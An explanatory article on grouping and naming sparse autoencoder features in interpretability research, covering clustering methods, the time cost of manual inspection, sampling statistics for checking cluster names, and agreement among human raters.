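# The limits of manual inspection for naming clusters of sparse autoencoder features

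## How features are grouped and named by hand

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to represent the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model, as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. These components, called features, are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by studying its internals. Training doesn't give the features names, so someone has to read the words and passages on which a feature is active and guess what they have in common. Many features are closely related, so researchers also sort them into clusters and name each cluster. How far to trust a cluster's name depends a good deal on how the cluster was formed and how much the person who named it read first.

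### What a sparse autoencoder does

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A single entry in the list seldom has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has entries, and gives each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many entries. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those directions.

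It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes one number for each feature $i$, the strength with which that feature is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

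The decoder vector $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstructed activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ whenever it is active. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards the original activation $\mathbf{x}$ while penalising the total strength of the features, so most features stay at zero on any given token.

A toy sparse autoencoder takes activations with two entries and has three features, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors with a bias of −0.2 each, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activation (2, 1), feature 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and feature 2 gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Feature 3 gets −1.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. The rebuilt activation is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.8), close to the original.

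Real dictionaries are far sparser. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with a million or more features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and no feature in the dictionary describes the rest.

To describe a feature in words, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature is active, and collect those passages as its activating examples. These are usually sorted with the strongest first; Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20. The strongest activations of one of their features are almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other monuments. A token list is a shorter summary, giving only the tokens on which the feature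 is most active or those most frequent near its strong activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases: a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" suggests mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" suggests misspelling.

### Forming clusters

Researchers group features mainly because dictionaries divide concepts more finely than people want. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an effect known as feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so describing the model as preparing to say "during" requires a group of features.

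The least demanding way to group features is to compare their decoder vectors, since this needs no text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the toy dictionary, features 2 and 3 have a cosine of 0.8 and every other pair has 0 or less, so 2 and 3 would be grouped together. An algorithm then turns these similarities into clusters. K-means starts with provisional centres, whose number the researcher chooses in advance. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every feature ends up in a cluster, whether or not it has close neighbours.

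HDBSCAN groups features whose vectors lie in dense regions, so the researcher need not choose the number of clusters in advance, and it labels features in low-density regions as noise. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has labeled more than 90% of the features at every layer as noise. The remaining features can still form coherent clusters. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, HDBSCAN has found a cluster of seventeen features for "northern", "southern", "Western" and other compass-direction words.

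*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links any two decoder vectors of a Mistral-7B dictionary whose cosine similarity is at least 0.5 and treats each connected component as a cluster. A chain of neighbours can therefore put two dissimilar features in the same cluster. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces each k-means centroid with a low-dimensional subspace to find features that jointly encode one variable.

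All of these methods count two features as similar when they make similar contributions to the model's activations. Such features often have similar meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye were further still. Relatedness fades gradually there, but a clustering algorithm has to draw a border somewhere. Around a feature for inner conflict, they found themes that blended into each other without clean clusters, though k-means would still have divided them into clusters.

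Similar decoder vectors also do not guarantee that features are active together. In the toy example features 2 and 3 are the closest pair, yet on the activation (2, 1) one was active and the other silent. A different family of methods therefore starts from the activations. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on numerical summaries (embeddings) of more than 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers, and counted for each pair of features the abstracts on which both were active:

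$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{jk}$$

Here $A_{ik}$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active on abstract $k$ and 0 otherwise. O'Neill and colleagues divided each count of shared abstracts by the number of abstracts on which feature $i$ is active. Suppose one feature is active on 100 abstracts, another on 20, and both on 15. The overlap is 15% of the first feature's abstracts and 75% of the second's, which suggests that the second covers a special case of the first one's topic. The researchers dropped links below 10%, kept the strongest links that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. Each resulting "feature family" has a broad parent and several narrow children, and families usually have five to seven members.

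The children of a family need not be active together. The typical ratio of parent–child to child–child co-occurrence was between about 7 and 12 in the astronomy dictionaries and between 1.2 and 3.5 in the computer science ones. So the members of a family are grouped mostly because they share a parent. The method also started only from features that a language model could already label well, which makes the families look neater than a whole dictionary would.

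Shared context is a looser criterion than co-activation, because two features can occur in the same kind of text without ever being active on the same token. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) used k-means to sort 2,048 features of a GPT-2 Small dictionary into ten clusters under each of three measures of similarity. The first was decoder cosine. The second compared counts of each feature's 30 most frequent tokens, which groups features with similar vocabulary. The third represented each feature as a small network of tokens that appear near each other around its strong activations, and compared the patterns of connections while ignoring which tokens they were. Under this third measure, two features with no tokens in common can share a cluster, for example if both are dense with punctuation. Clustering by network pattern produced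 at least one cluster in which ordinary alphabetic features were the largest group, while clustering by decoder cosine produced none.

The remaining approach gives up on clusters that hold across all text. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and finally the output, while a model answered one particular prompt. Researchers simplify it by merging features that do the same job into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the opening of a made-up organisation's name and acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each tuned to a different form or context of the word. For this prompt all that mattered was the initial D, and all three had positive effects on the same later features, so they became one box in the diagram. (These features come from a cross-layer transcoder,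 a relative of the SAE that imitates a model's processing steps instead of rebuilding its activations.)

Features are considered similar if they play the same role, but what counts as the same role depends on the analysis. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features by the contexts in which they are active, and sometimes by their effect on the output or their connections. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but found no method that covered the groupings they needed. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player. This grouping is reasonable for that prompt, but the name would be wrong for the feature in other contexts.

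Supernodes, which are groups of features, are small: the 15 hand-annotated graphs studied in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) had an average of 6.6 supernodes, with an average of 4.9 features in each. Annotating one such graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours, so Patel, Zhang and Hu used a language model to group the features.

### Naming a cluster

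Suppose k-means has put forty features into one cluster. (The cluster and everything in the table below are invented.) Reading forty sets of examples is tedious, so the researcher picks a few members, often the ones nearest the centre, as Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues did to illustrate their clusters. Here the researcher picks features A, B and C and reads their token lists, then some passages.

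| Invented member | Token list | Passage on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| A | stir, whisk, fold | "Fold in the egg whites and stir until smooth." |
| B | chop, slice, peel | "Peel the carrots and slice them thinly." |
| C | boil, simmer, drain | "Simmer for ten minutes, then drain." |
| D | rinse, soak, season | "Soak the beans overnight and rinse them well." |

The researcher immediately sees a theme and names the cluster "cooking". To be safe, they check one more feature in the cluster, find that it fits, and move on.

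The name "Instructions" would have fitted just as well. Every token in the table is a verb that can open a command, and every passage contains instructions. Recipes are about food and consist of commands, so both names pass every check as long as the examples come from recipes. Reading the other thirty-six members would not help if their examples also come from recipes. Distinguishing the names requires text with only one of the two properties, such as "She had whisked the eggs before he woke", which describes cooking without giving a command, or "Fold the sheet along the dotted line", which gives a command unrelated to cooking. The procedure as described never calls for such sentences, and someone would have to think of the rival name before knowing to look for them.

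Careful researchers sometimes test a feature on new inputs to choose between possible names. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, which could have been a feature for typos, for Python or for bugs. It was also active on bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They therefore interpreted it as a feature for a broad range of errors in code.

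Experienced readers have also misnamed features when they relied on examples alone. Ameisen and colleagues studied features involved in addition and concluded from one feature's passages that it represented sums ending in 5. It was actually active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 42 + 33. The researchers could discover the mistake because two-digit addition, unlike cooking, is a small enough domain to check completely.

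To label features in an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues consulted not only passages but also the tokens that each feature directly promotes or suppresses in the output and the other features it connects to. They found labelling easiest near the model's input and output, where features are tied to particular words, and hardest in the middle layers, where features are more abstract.

### Three claims behind one name

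Someone who names a cluster "cooking" may mean only that its members are active on text about cooking. This claim combines what Templeton and colleagues call specificity, meaning that the text is about cooking whenever a feature is active, with sensitivity, meaning that the feature is reliably active on text about cooking. They report that sensitivity is harder to measure. It can also be unclear whether the name should hold for each member or only for the group as a whole. Member B of the invented cluster would be a poor detector of cooking in general, since it is inactive on text about cooking that doesn't require a knife.

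Passages on which a feature is active are poor evidence of how it affects the model's output, though a reader may take the name to mean that the features make the model talk about cooking. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on later layers, and they list an interpretable effect and an interpretable trigger as separate requirements. The direct way to test the effect is to change the feature and watch the output. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the effect matched the trigger. The two might not match in the invented cluster. Features active on "peel" and "slice" could mainly raise the probability that a vegetable comes next, and a name for that effect would be different.

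On the most ambitious reading, a cluster named "cooking" is a real unit of the model, which the model computes with as a whole. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether even single features are fundamental to models or just a convenient description after the fact. A cluster also depends on the choice of a similarity measure, an algorithm, and a threshold or number of groups. K-means set to ten clusters returns ten even from random vectors, so getting a cluster isn't evidence that it is a real unit. Researchers need statistical tests to find out whether its members belong together more than expected by chance.

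*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for such claims separately. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence even for a claim about what activates a feature. For moderate support, the label must predict the feature's activity on passages the labeller has not seen, including some where the feature should be inactive. The label "cooking", which the researcher wrote after reading four token lists, is therefore still a hypothesis. Co-activation is also weak evidence for a role in the model's computation, which limits what clusters formed by co-activation can show.

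### How large the dictionaries are

The first dictionaries were small enough that a person could conceivably read a fair share of their features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model and concentrated on one with 4,096. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues drew their sample from a GPT-2 Small dictionary of 24,576 features. Kim and colleagues put the typical range today at 16,384 to 262,144. For Google's Gemma 3 models, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 262,000.

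The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are larger still, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million to inspect. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have between 300,000 and 30 million features across all layers. Kim and colleagues find that researchers who inspect features by hand typically look at only around a hundred, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384.

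## What reading by hand costs

The usual excuse for checking only a hundred features out of 16,384 is that reading takes too long, but it is hard to find out how long it takes. The figures people quote are estimates, mostly for attribution graphs, and the best timed record is for an easier task than naming.

### Hours per graph

Patel and colleagues say that annotating an attribution graph takes one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues write only that a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting validation. This is an impression of how the work tends to go, and getting the overall picture involves less work than annotating a graph in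 full.

The quoted figure of one to two hours also covers only the cases where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each success would take four to eight hours in total. The failures probably took less time, since a researcher can give up early on a hopeless graph.

Anthropic's March 2025 announcement estimated that reading an attribution graph by hand takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. This estimate may be higher than others because it includes some validation. Another estimate, about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer, comes from a remark in a video by Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and build attribution graphs. One researcher who repeats that figure had earlier spent several days annotating a single graph from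 printouts, so practice and a good interface seem to matter a lot.

The three figures roughly agree, but all are informal estimates of work with similar tools. In a 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still list as an open question whether researchers can systematically measure the time from noticing a behaviour to finding a correct hypothesis about it.

Reading features by hand takes hours because the graphs are large. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning removes about nine nodes in ten. They sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable, so someone still had to open the features and read them.

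Even an annotated graph leaves most of its features unnamed. The hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues studied had an average of 33.7 features in supernodes, whereas a graph pruned to the level they used has about 585 features, so the annotators had grouped roughly 6% of the features. If each graph took one to two hours, they would have spent two to four minutes per grouped feature. Each new prompt needs a new graph, which has to be annotated from scratch. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate 1,000 graphs. Annotating these by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six months to a year of full-time work (counting 2,000 hours as a year).

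### Seconds per judgement

Kim and colleagues did record times. Three experts used their system, DECODE, to look for faults in a dictionary of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, and made 473 judgements in 371 minutes. These are the totals for the three experts together:

| What the expert judged | Judgements | Minutes | Seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily | 197 | 119 | 36 |
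| Whether ready-made explanations fit a feature | 129 | 107 | 50 |
| What went wrong when they did not fit | 147 | 145 | 59 |
| All judgements | 473 | 371 | 47 |

At 47 seconds per judgement, judging every feature in the dictionary once would take 214 hours. That is a little over five weeks of full-time work and would cost about $15,000 at the $70 an hour that the experts received. A laboratory that cared enough about this dictionary could pay for that. But the dictionary covers only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, and judging the features of all forty or so layers would take more than four years of full-time work.

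The 47-second figure also underestimates how long naming takes, because the experts never wrote a name. They saw explanations that three language models had already written, along with scores and highlighted tokens, and chose from a short list of verdicts. Recognising that "words about absence" fits a set of passages is quicker than coming up with the phrase. The experts must also have skimmed, because each comparison of two features showed sixteen passages, and 36 seconds allows a little over two seconds per passage.

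Many features needed more than one judgement before they had a final diagnosis, so the experts averaged 80 seconds for each of the 279 final diagnoses they made by hand. At that rate, the 214 hours become 363. One of the researchers later built a reference set by going through 233 of the features with a language model's written reasons to consult. This took about eight hours, or roughly two minutes per feature.

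Here is what the fastest and slowest of these rates imply for larger dictionaries:

| Features to judge | At 47 seconds each | At 2.06 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (the dictionary in the DECODE sessions) | 214 hours | 563 hours |
| 262,144 (the top of today's typical range) | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 12 million (features seen active in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary) | 78 years | 206 years |
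| 34 million (all features in that dictionary) | 222 years | 584 years |

These estimates are extrapolated from three experts who each worked for about two hours, and they could be too high or too low. The system often showed the experts ambiguous features rather than a random selection, which probably slowed them down. But nobody keeps up the pace of a two-hour session for five weeks. All three experts took longer per judgement at each successive stage. They found the last stage the hardest, but tiredness may explain some of the slowdown, since they all did the stages in the same order. Even at ten times the estimated speed, the largest dictionary would still need more than twenty years of work.

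### Comparing features in pairs

Some faults are visible only when two features are side by side. One expert in the DECODE sessions found a feature for words that start with "sta" and another that was active only on "state", each with an accurate explanation of its own. Finding all such cases by reading would mean comparing every feature with every other one. A dictionary of $N$ features has

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

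pairs, which comes to about 134 million for 16,384 features. At 36 seconds per pair, reading them would take about 680 years, three times as long as a single pass through the 34 million features of the largest Claude dictionary. Doubling the size of the dictionary roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Comparing only pairs within the same cluster still leaves a lot of reading. A cluster of forty features has 780 pairs, which would take nearly eight hours to compare, while judging the forty features one by one would take about half an hour. Dividing all 16,384 features into clusters of forty would give about 410 clusters and 320,000 pairs within them, or 1.6 years of reading.

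Kim and colleagues therefore automate most of the comparisons. By default, their system accepts any feature whose decoder vector has no neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and the experts read only some of the remaining pairs. This is sensible, but nobody would check an arbitrary division between two features with dissimilar decoder vectors.

### What a small sample can establish

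Nobody has to read everything to learn something about the whole. Suppose a researcher draws 100 features at random, checks their names, and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all the names in the dictionary is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the names are wrong. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of features read. A bound of 1% requires reading 299 features without finding an error, which takes about four hours at the DECODE rate. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 features without an error, which takes 39 hours.

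A random sample of a hundred features estimates the error rate about as well for a dictionary of 34 million features as for one of 16,384, so reading only 0.6% of a dictionary isn't a problem in itself. A stronger objection is that the sample doesn't show which of the remaining names are wrong. At an error rate of 3%, about 490 names would be wrong in the smaller dictionary and about a million in the larger. A sample can also easily miss rare features. If one feature in a thousand is of some kind that matters, a random hundred will contain none of them 90% of the time.

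If ten names in a sample of 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 5% to 18%, which is wider than people tend to expect.

A random sample of a hundred features is no use for checking a particular cluster. With 410 clusters, it would miss about 320 entirely and include only one feature from most of the others. Each cluster needs its own sample, and researchers save time by keeping these samples small. Reading three members from each cluster takes about 16 hours instead of 214.

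If 30% of a cluster's members don't fit its name, the chance that three random members all fit is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so about one such cluster in three would pass a check of three members. The table gives the chance of passing for other cases, assuming that the cluster is large and the reader judges every member correctly.

| Members that do not fit the name | One member read | Three read | Nine read |
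|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.2% |

Someone who reads nine members of a cluster with 30% misfits will find a misfit at least 95% of the time, but reading nine from every cluster would take about 48 hours. If they read only three members and all of them fit, up to 63% of the cluster could still be misfits at the same 95% confidence level.

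The way people usually name clusters provides even weaker evidence than this. In the invented cooking example, features A, B and C can't count as tests of the name, because the researcher chose it to fit them and would have picked a different one if they had been about gardening. Only feature D was a test. A single success is compatible with almost any share of misfits, since the 95% upper bound on that share is 95%.

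### Why the centre of a cluster is a bad place to sample

All of these calculations require randomly chosen members of the cluster, but researchers often read the ones nearest the centre. Those members tend to be similar to each other, which makes them useful for suggesting a name. They are a poor test of that name because features that don't belong are more likely to be near the edge.

Suppose a cluster of forty features is named "cooking", but the name doesn't fit the twelve features farthest from the centre. Three features picked at random would all fit the name about a third of the time, while the three nearest the centre would always fit. Even a careful researcher who kept reading outwards from the centre would have to read twenty-eight features that fit before reaching one that didn't, and would surely stop long before then.

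Reading only the features nearest a cluster's centre can also produce a name that is too vague. Suppose half of a cluster is about recipes and half about laboratory procedures. The centre is an average, so it falls between the two groups, and the nearest features may be ones for "heat" or "mix" that are typical of neither. A name based on them could be too vague for nearly everything in the cluster. The reader can't correct for this afterwards without knowing how the features that don't fit the name are arranged.

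The features the experts labelled in the DECODE sessions have a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues chose them to train a classifier that would label the rest. They started with typical cases and then chose cases that were difficult for the classifier. This is a good use of an expert's time, but the share of faulty features among the labelled ones is not an estimate of the share in the whole dictionary. One expert suggested that the system also show a random sample of the labels to which the classifier gave high confidence.

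A reader can name a cluster after reading a few central members, then test the name on members drawn at random from the rest. This takes no longer than reading the same number of features from the centre outwards.

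## How well human judges agree

Reading a sample of features exposes wrong names only if the reader judges each feature correctly. There is no answer key, so the nearest substitute is to have several people judge the same features and compare their answers. The first rating studies did not do this.

### The first rating studies

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. Their human judgements came from one person, Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had helped write the scoring rubric. He scored 162 features and neurons blind, each out of 14. For each one, he formed an interpretation, then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the feature's effects on the output fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

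Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples, so Jermyn scored 412 separate bands of activation strength. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Weaker activations fitted his interpretations less well.

A gap that wide, from a blind scorer, is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. The score of 12 is weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct, because points are given for being confident, specific and consistent with the examples. In the invented cluster, "cooking" would have received most of those points even if the right name was "instructions".

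Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether gated SAEs had more interpretable features than standard ones. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Raters looked for an explanation, mainly of the examples that activated the feature most strongly, and wrote down any they found. They then rated whether the feature was interpretable as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated SAE features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.26.

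The same group's *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared three types of SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. This time they saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and said whether the feature was mostly "monosemantic" (having a single meaning). The three types received similar ratings.

Both studies compared SAEs to find out which is better, so it made sense to spread the raters over as many features as possible. But each of the 342 features in the Gated study received only one rating, so we can't tell from the ratings whether two people would have agreed on any of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could only test whether some raters were more generous than others. They found weak evidence of this, clearer for Gemma-7B (p = 0.03) than for Pythia (p = 0.13), and concluded that the labelling still had "a significant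 subjective component".

These raters' task did not include naming a feature that someone else had already named, testing an explanation on new text, or judging whether several features belonged together. Two raters could both have answered "Yes" for a feature in the cooking cluster even if one wrote "cooking" and the other "instructions".

### Agreement beyond chance

When two people do judge the same features, the share of features on which they agree can mislead, because even people who answer at random agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

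$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each judge kept their own proportions of answers but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges decide whether the name "cooking" fits each of 100 invented features:

| | Judge B: fits | Judge B: doesn't fit | Total |
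|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: fits | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge A: doesn't fit | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two judges both say "fits" for 45 of the 100 features and both say "doesn't fit" for 35, so their observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.80. By chance they would both say "fits" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the features and both say "doesn't fit" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so their expected agreement, $P_e$, is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

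Kappa can also be alarmingly low when little is wrong. Suppose each judge accepts the name for 90 of the 100 features, with both accepting it for 82 and both rejecting it for 2. They now agree on 84 features, more than before, but we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa falls to 0.11. This often happens with good clusters, where the name fits nearly every member, so anyone who reports a kappa for a cluster should also report the table of counts.

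Raw agreement can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted where 30 features would be active, and 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, a language model. That figure would be unimpressive if nearly all the right answers were "inactive". It also doesn't show how well the three annotators agreed with each other.

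Two annotators judged the same 40 features for *From Input to Output* (2026). They agreed on whether a machine-written interpretation was plausible for 37 of the 40, a kappa of 0.826. They agreed on only 70% when assigning each feature a "relation label" from a set of categories, a kappa of 0.576. The gap remains after correcting for chance, so it seems easier to agree on whether an interpretation is plausible than on a category. With only 40 features, though, two more disagreements about plausibility would have lowered the kappa for that question to about 0.71.

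People can also agree simply because their labels are broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that experts had annotated for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, with an average length of about three words, and they called 101 of the features "plural nouns". Some of those 101 features may do the same thing at different places in the model. But two people who labelled them all "plural nouns" would agree perfectly without distinguishing one feature from another.

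### Three experts and one dictionary

The three experts who timed their work with DECODE also produced the most detailed record of human disagreement about SAE features. They had one to three years of experience in interpretability. After a half-hour tutorial, they worked separately on the same 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b and had to put each feature into one of five categories.

The expert first compared pairs of similar features, and called a pair "incoherent splitting" if the two divided one concept with no sensible boundary. For each remaining feature, the expert read twenty passages, drawn evenly from four bands of activation strength, alongside explanations from three language models. If the explanations captured the pattern, the feature was "well-explained". Otherwise, the expert gave one of three reasons. "Missed syntax" means the explanations left out a surface pattern, such as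 a shared word ending, and "missed context" means they left out a topic or tone. "Noisy activation" means the passages had no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the SAE.

Kim and colleagues report kappas between 0.481 and 0.663 for the pairs of experts. If chance agreement was about a third, as the mix of categories the experts assigned by hand implies, the pairs agreed on roughly 65% to 78% of features. Two trained people with the same passages, explanations and definitions would therefore disagree about one feature in every three to five.

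The kappas may be very imprecise. The system selected a different set of features for each expert, and the published counts imply that the three pairs of experts shared only 16, 18 and 25 hand-labelled features. If the kappas were calculated from these shared features, the 95% confidence interval around a middling value runs from very roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The difference in agreement between the best and worst pairs could easily be due to chance.

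The experts disagreed mainly about how many passages may fail to fit an explanation before a feature counts as "noisy activation" rather than "well-explained". Anyone who names a cluster has to make the same choice, usually without stating it. In the invented table, judge A would report that 60% of the features fit the name and judge B that 50% do, and neither has made an obvious mistake.

Agreement doesn't show who is right, so Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with their reference set, which covers the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned a final category by hand. The researcher who settled the reference labels consulted reasons given by the language model Claude Opus 4.8 but did not see the experts' labels.

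They measured the match with F1, which combines two shares for each category. Precision is the share of features placed in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of features belonging there that were placed in it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories. It prevents a judge from scoring well by getting only the common categories right, but it gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. "Missed syntax" and "missed context" had 16 and 11 features in the reference set, so two categories with only 27 of the 233 features account for two fifths of the score.

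| Labels compared with the reference set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One expert, labels given by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, labels spread by a classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert, both kinds together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |
| A rule that uses automated scores alone | 0.36 |

Only the first row concerns human reading, and its scores, 0.60 to 0.65, aren't very high. An expert could score below 1 by misreading the passages or by understanding a category differently from the researcher who settled the reference set. Kim and colleagues say that the set reflects one author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth. The scores are therefore best read as another measure of agreement, between an expert who had been taught the categories that day and a person who helped devise them.

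Pooling the three experts' labels raised the score for the complete labelling from 0.41 to 0.62, which is only about the level the experts had each reached on the features they labelled by hand (0.60, 0.65 and 0.63). Most of the improvement came from replacing classifier labels with hand labels, because a feature that one expert had not read had usually been read by another. This changed 259 labels, counted across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Majority voting could only apply to the 33 features that more than one expert had labelled, and it changed 21 labels for a net gain of 9. It is plausible that having several people judge the same feature helps, but the only evidence for it here is that net gain of 9 labels.

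### Labels for features nobody read

Each expert assigned final categories by hand to about a hundred features or fewer. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between categories from labelled examples, assigned nearly all the rest. After the pairwise stage, it represented each feature by eleven numbers summarising the automated scores, how far the three explanations agreed, and how the feature activates. It had no access to the passages, so it couldn't learn anything an expert noticed in the text that those numbers didn't capture.

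The table gives the number of features each expert put in a category by hand, followed by the total after the classifier had finished.

| Category | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
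| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

The first expert's two examples of "missed context" led to 731 features being given that label. For "missed syntax", the first expert started with three examples and the second with six, and their totals differ by a factor of seventeen. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels are not a reliable guide to what went wrong with an individual feature.

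They are more confident about the broad picture, because "noisy activation" came out as by far the most common fault for all three experts, at 43% to 46% of the dictionary. This is some evidence that the SAE causes more trouble than the explanations do. But similar totals can hide disagreement about which features are noisy, and the three totals aren't independent, since the same type of classifier produced them from the same eleven numbers. The category may also be too broad, because features with two clear but unrelated meanings have no category of their own and an expert could reasonably have called them noisy.

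The low scores of 0.23 to 0.29 probably understate the classifier's performance, because the reference set contains only features that the system picked for the experts, including the deliberately difficult ones. The classifier may do better on ordinary features, but nobody checked a random sample.

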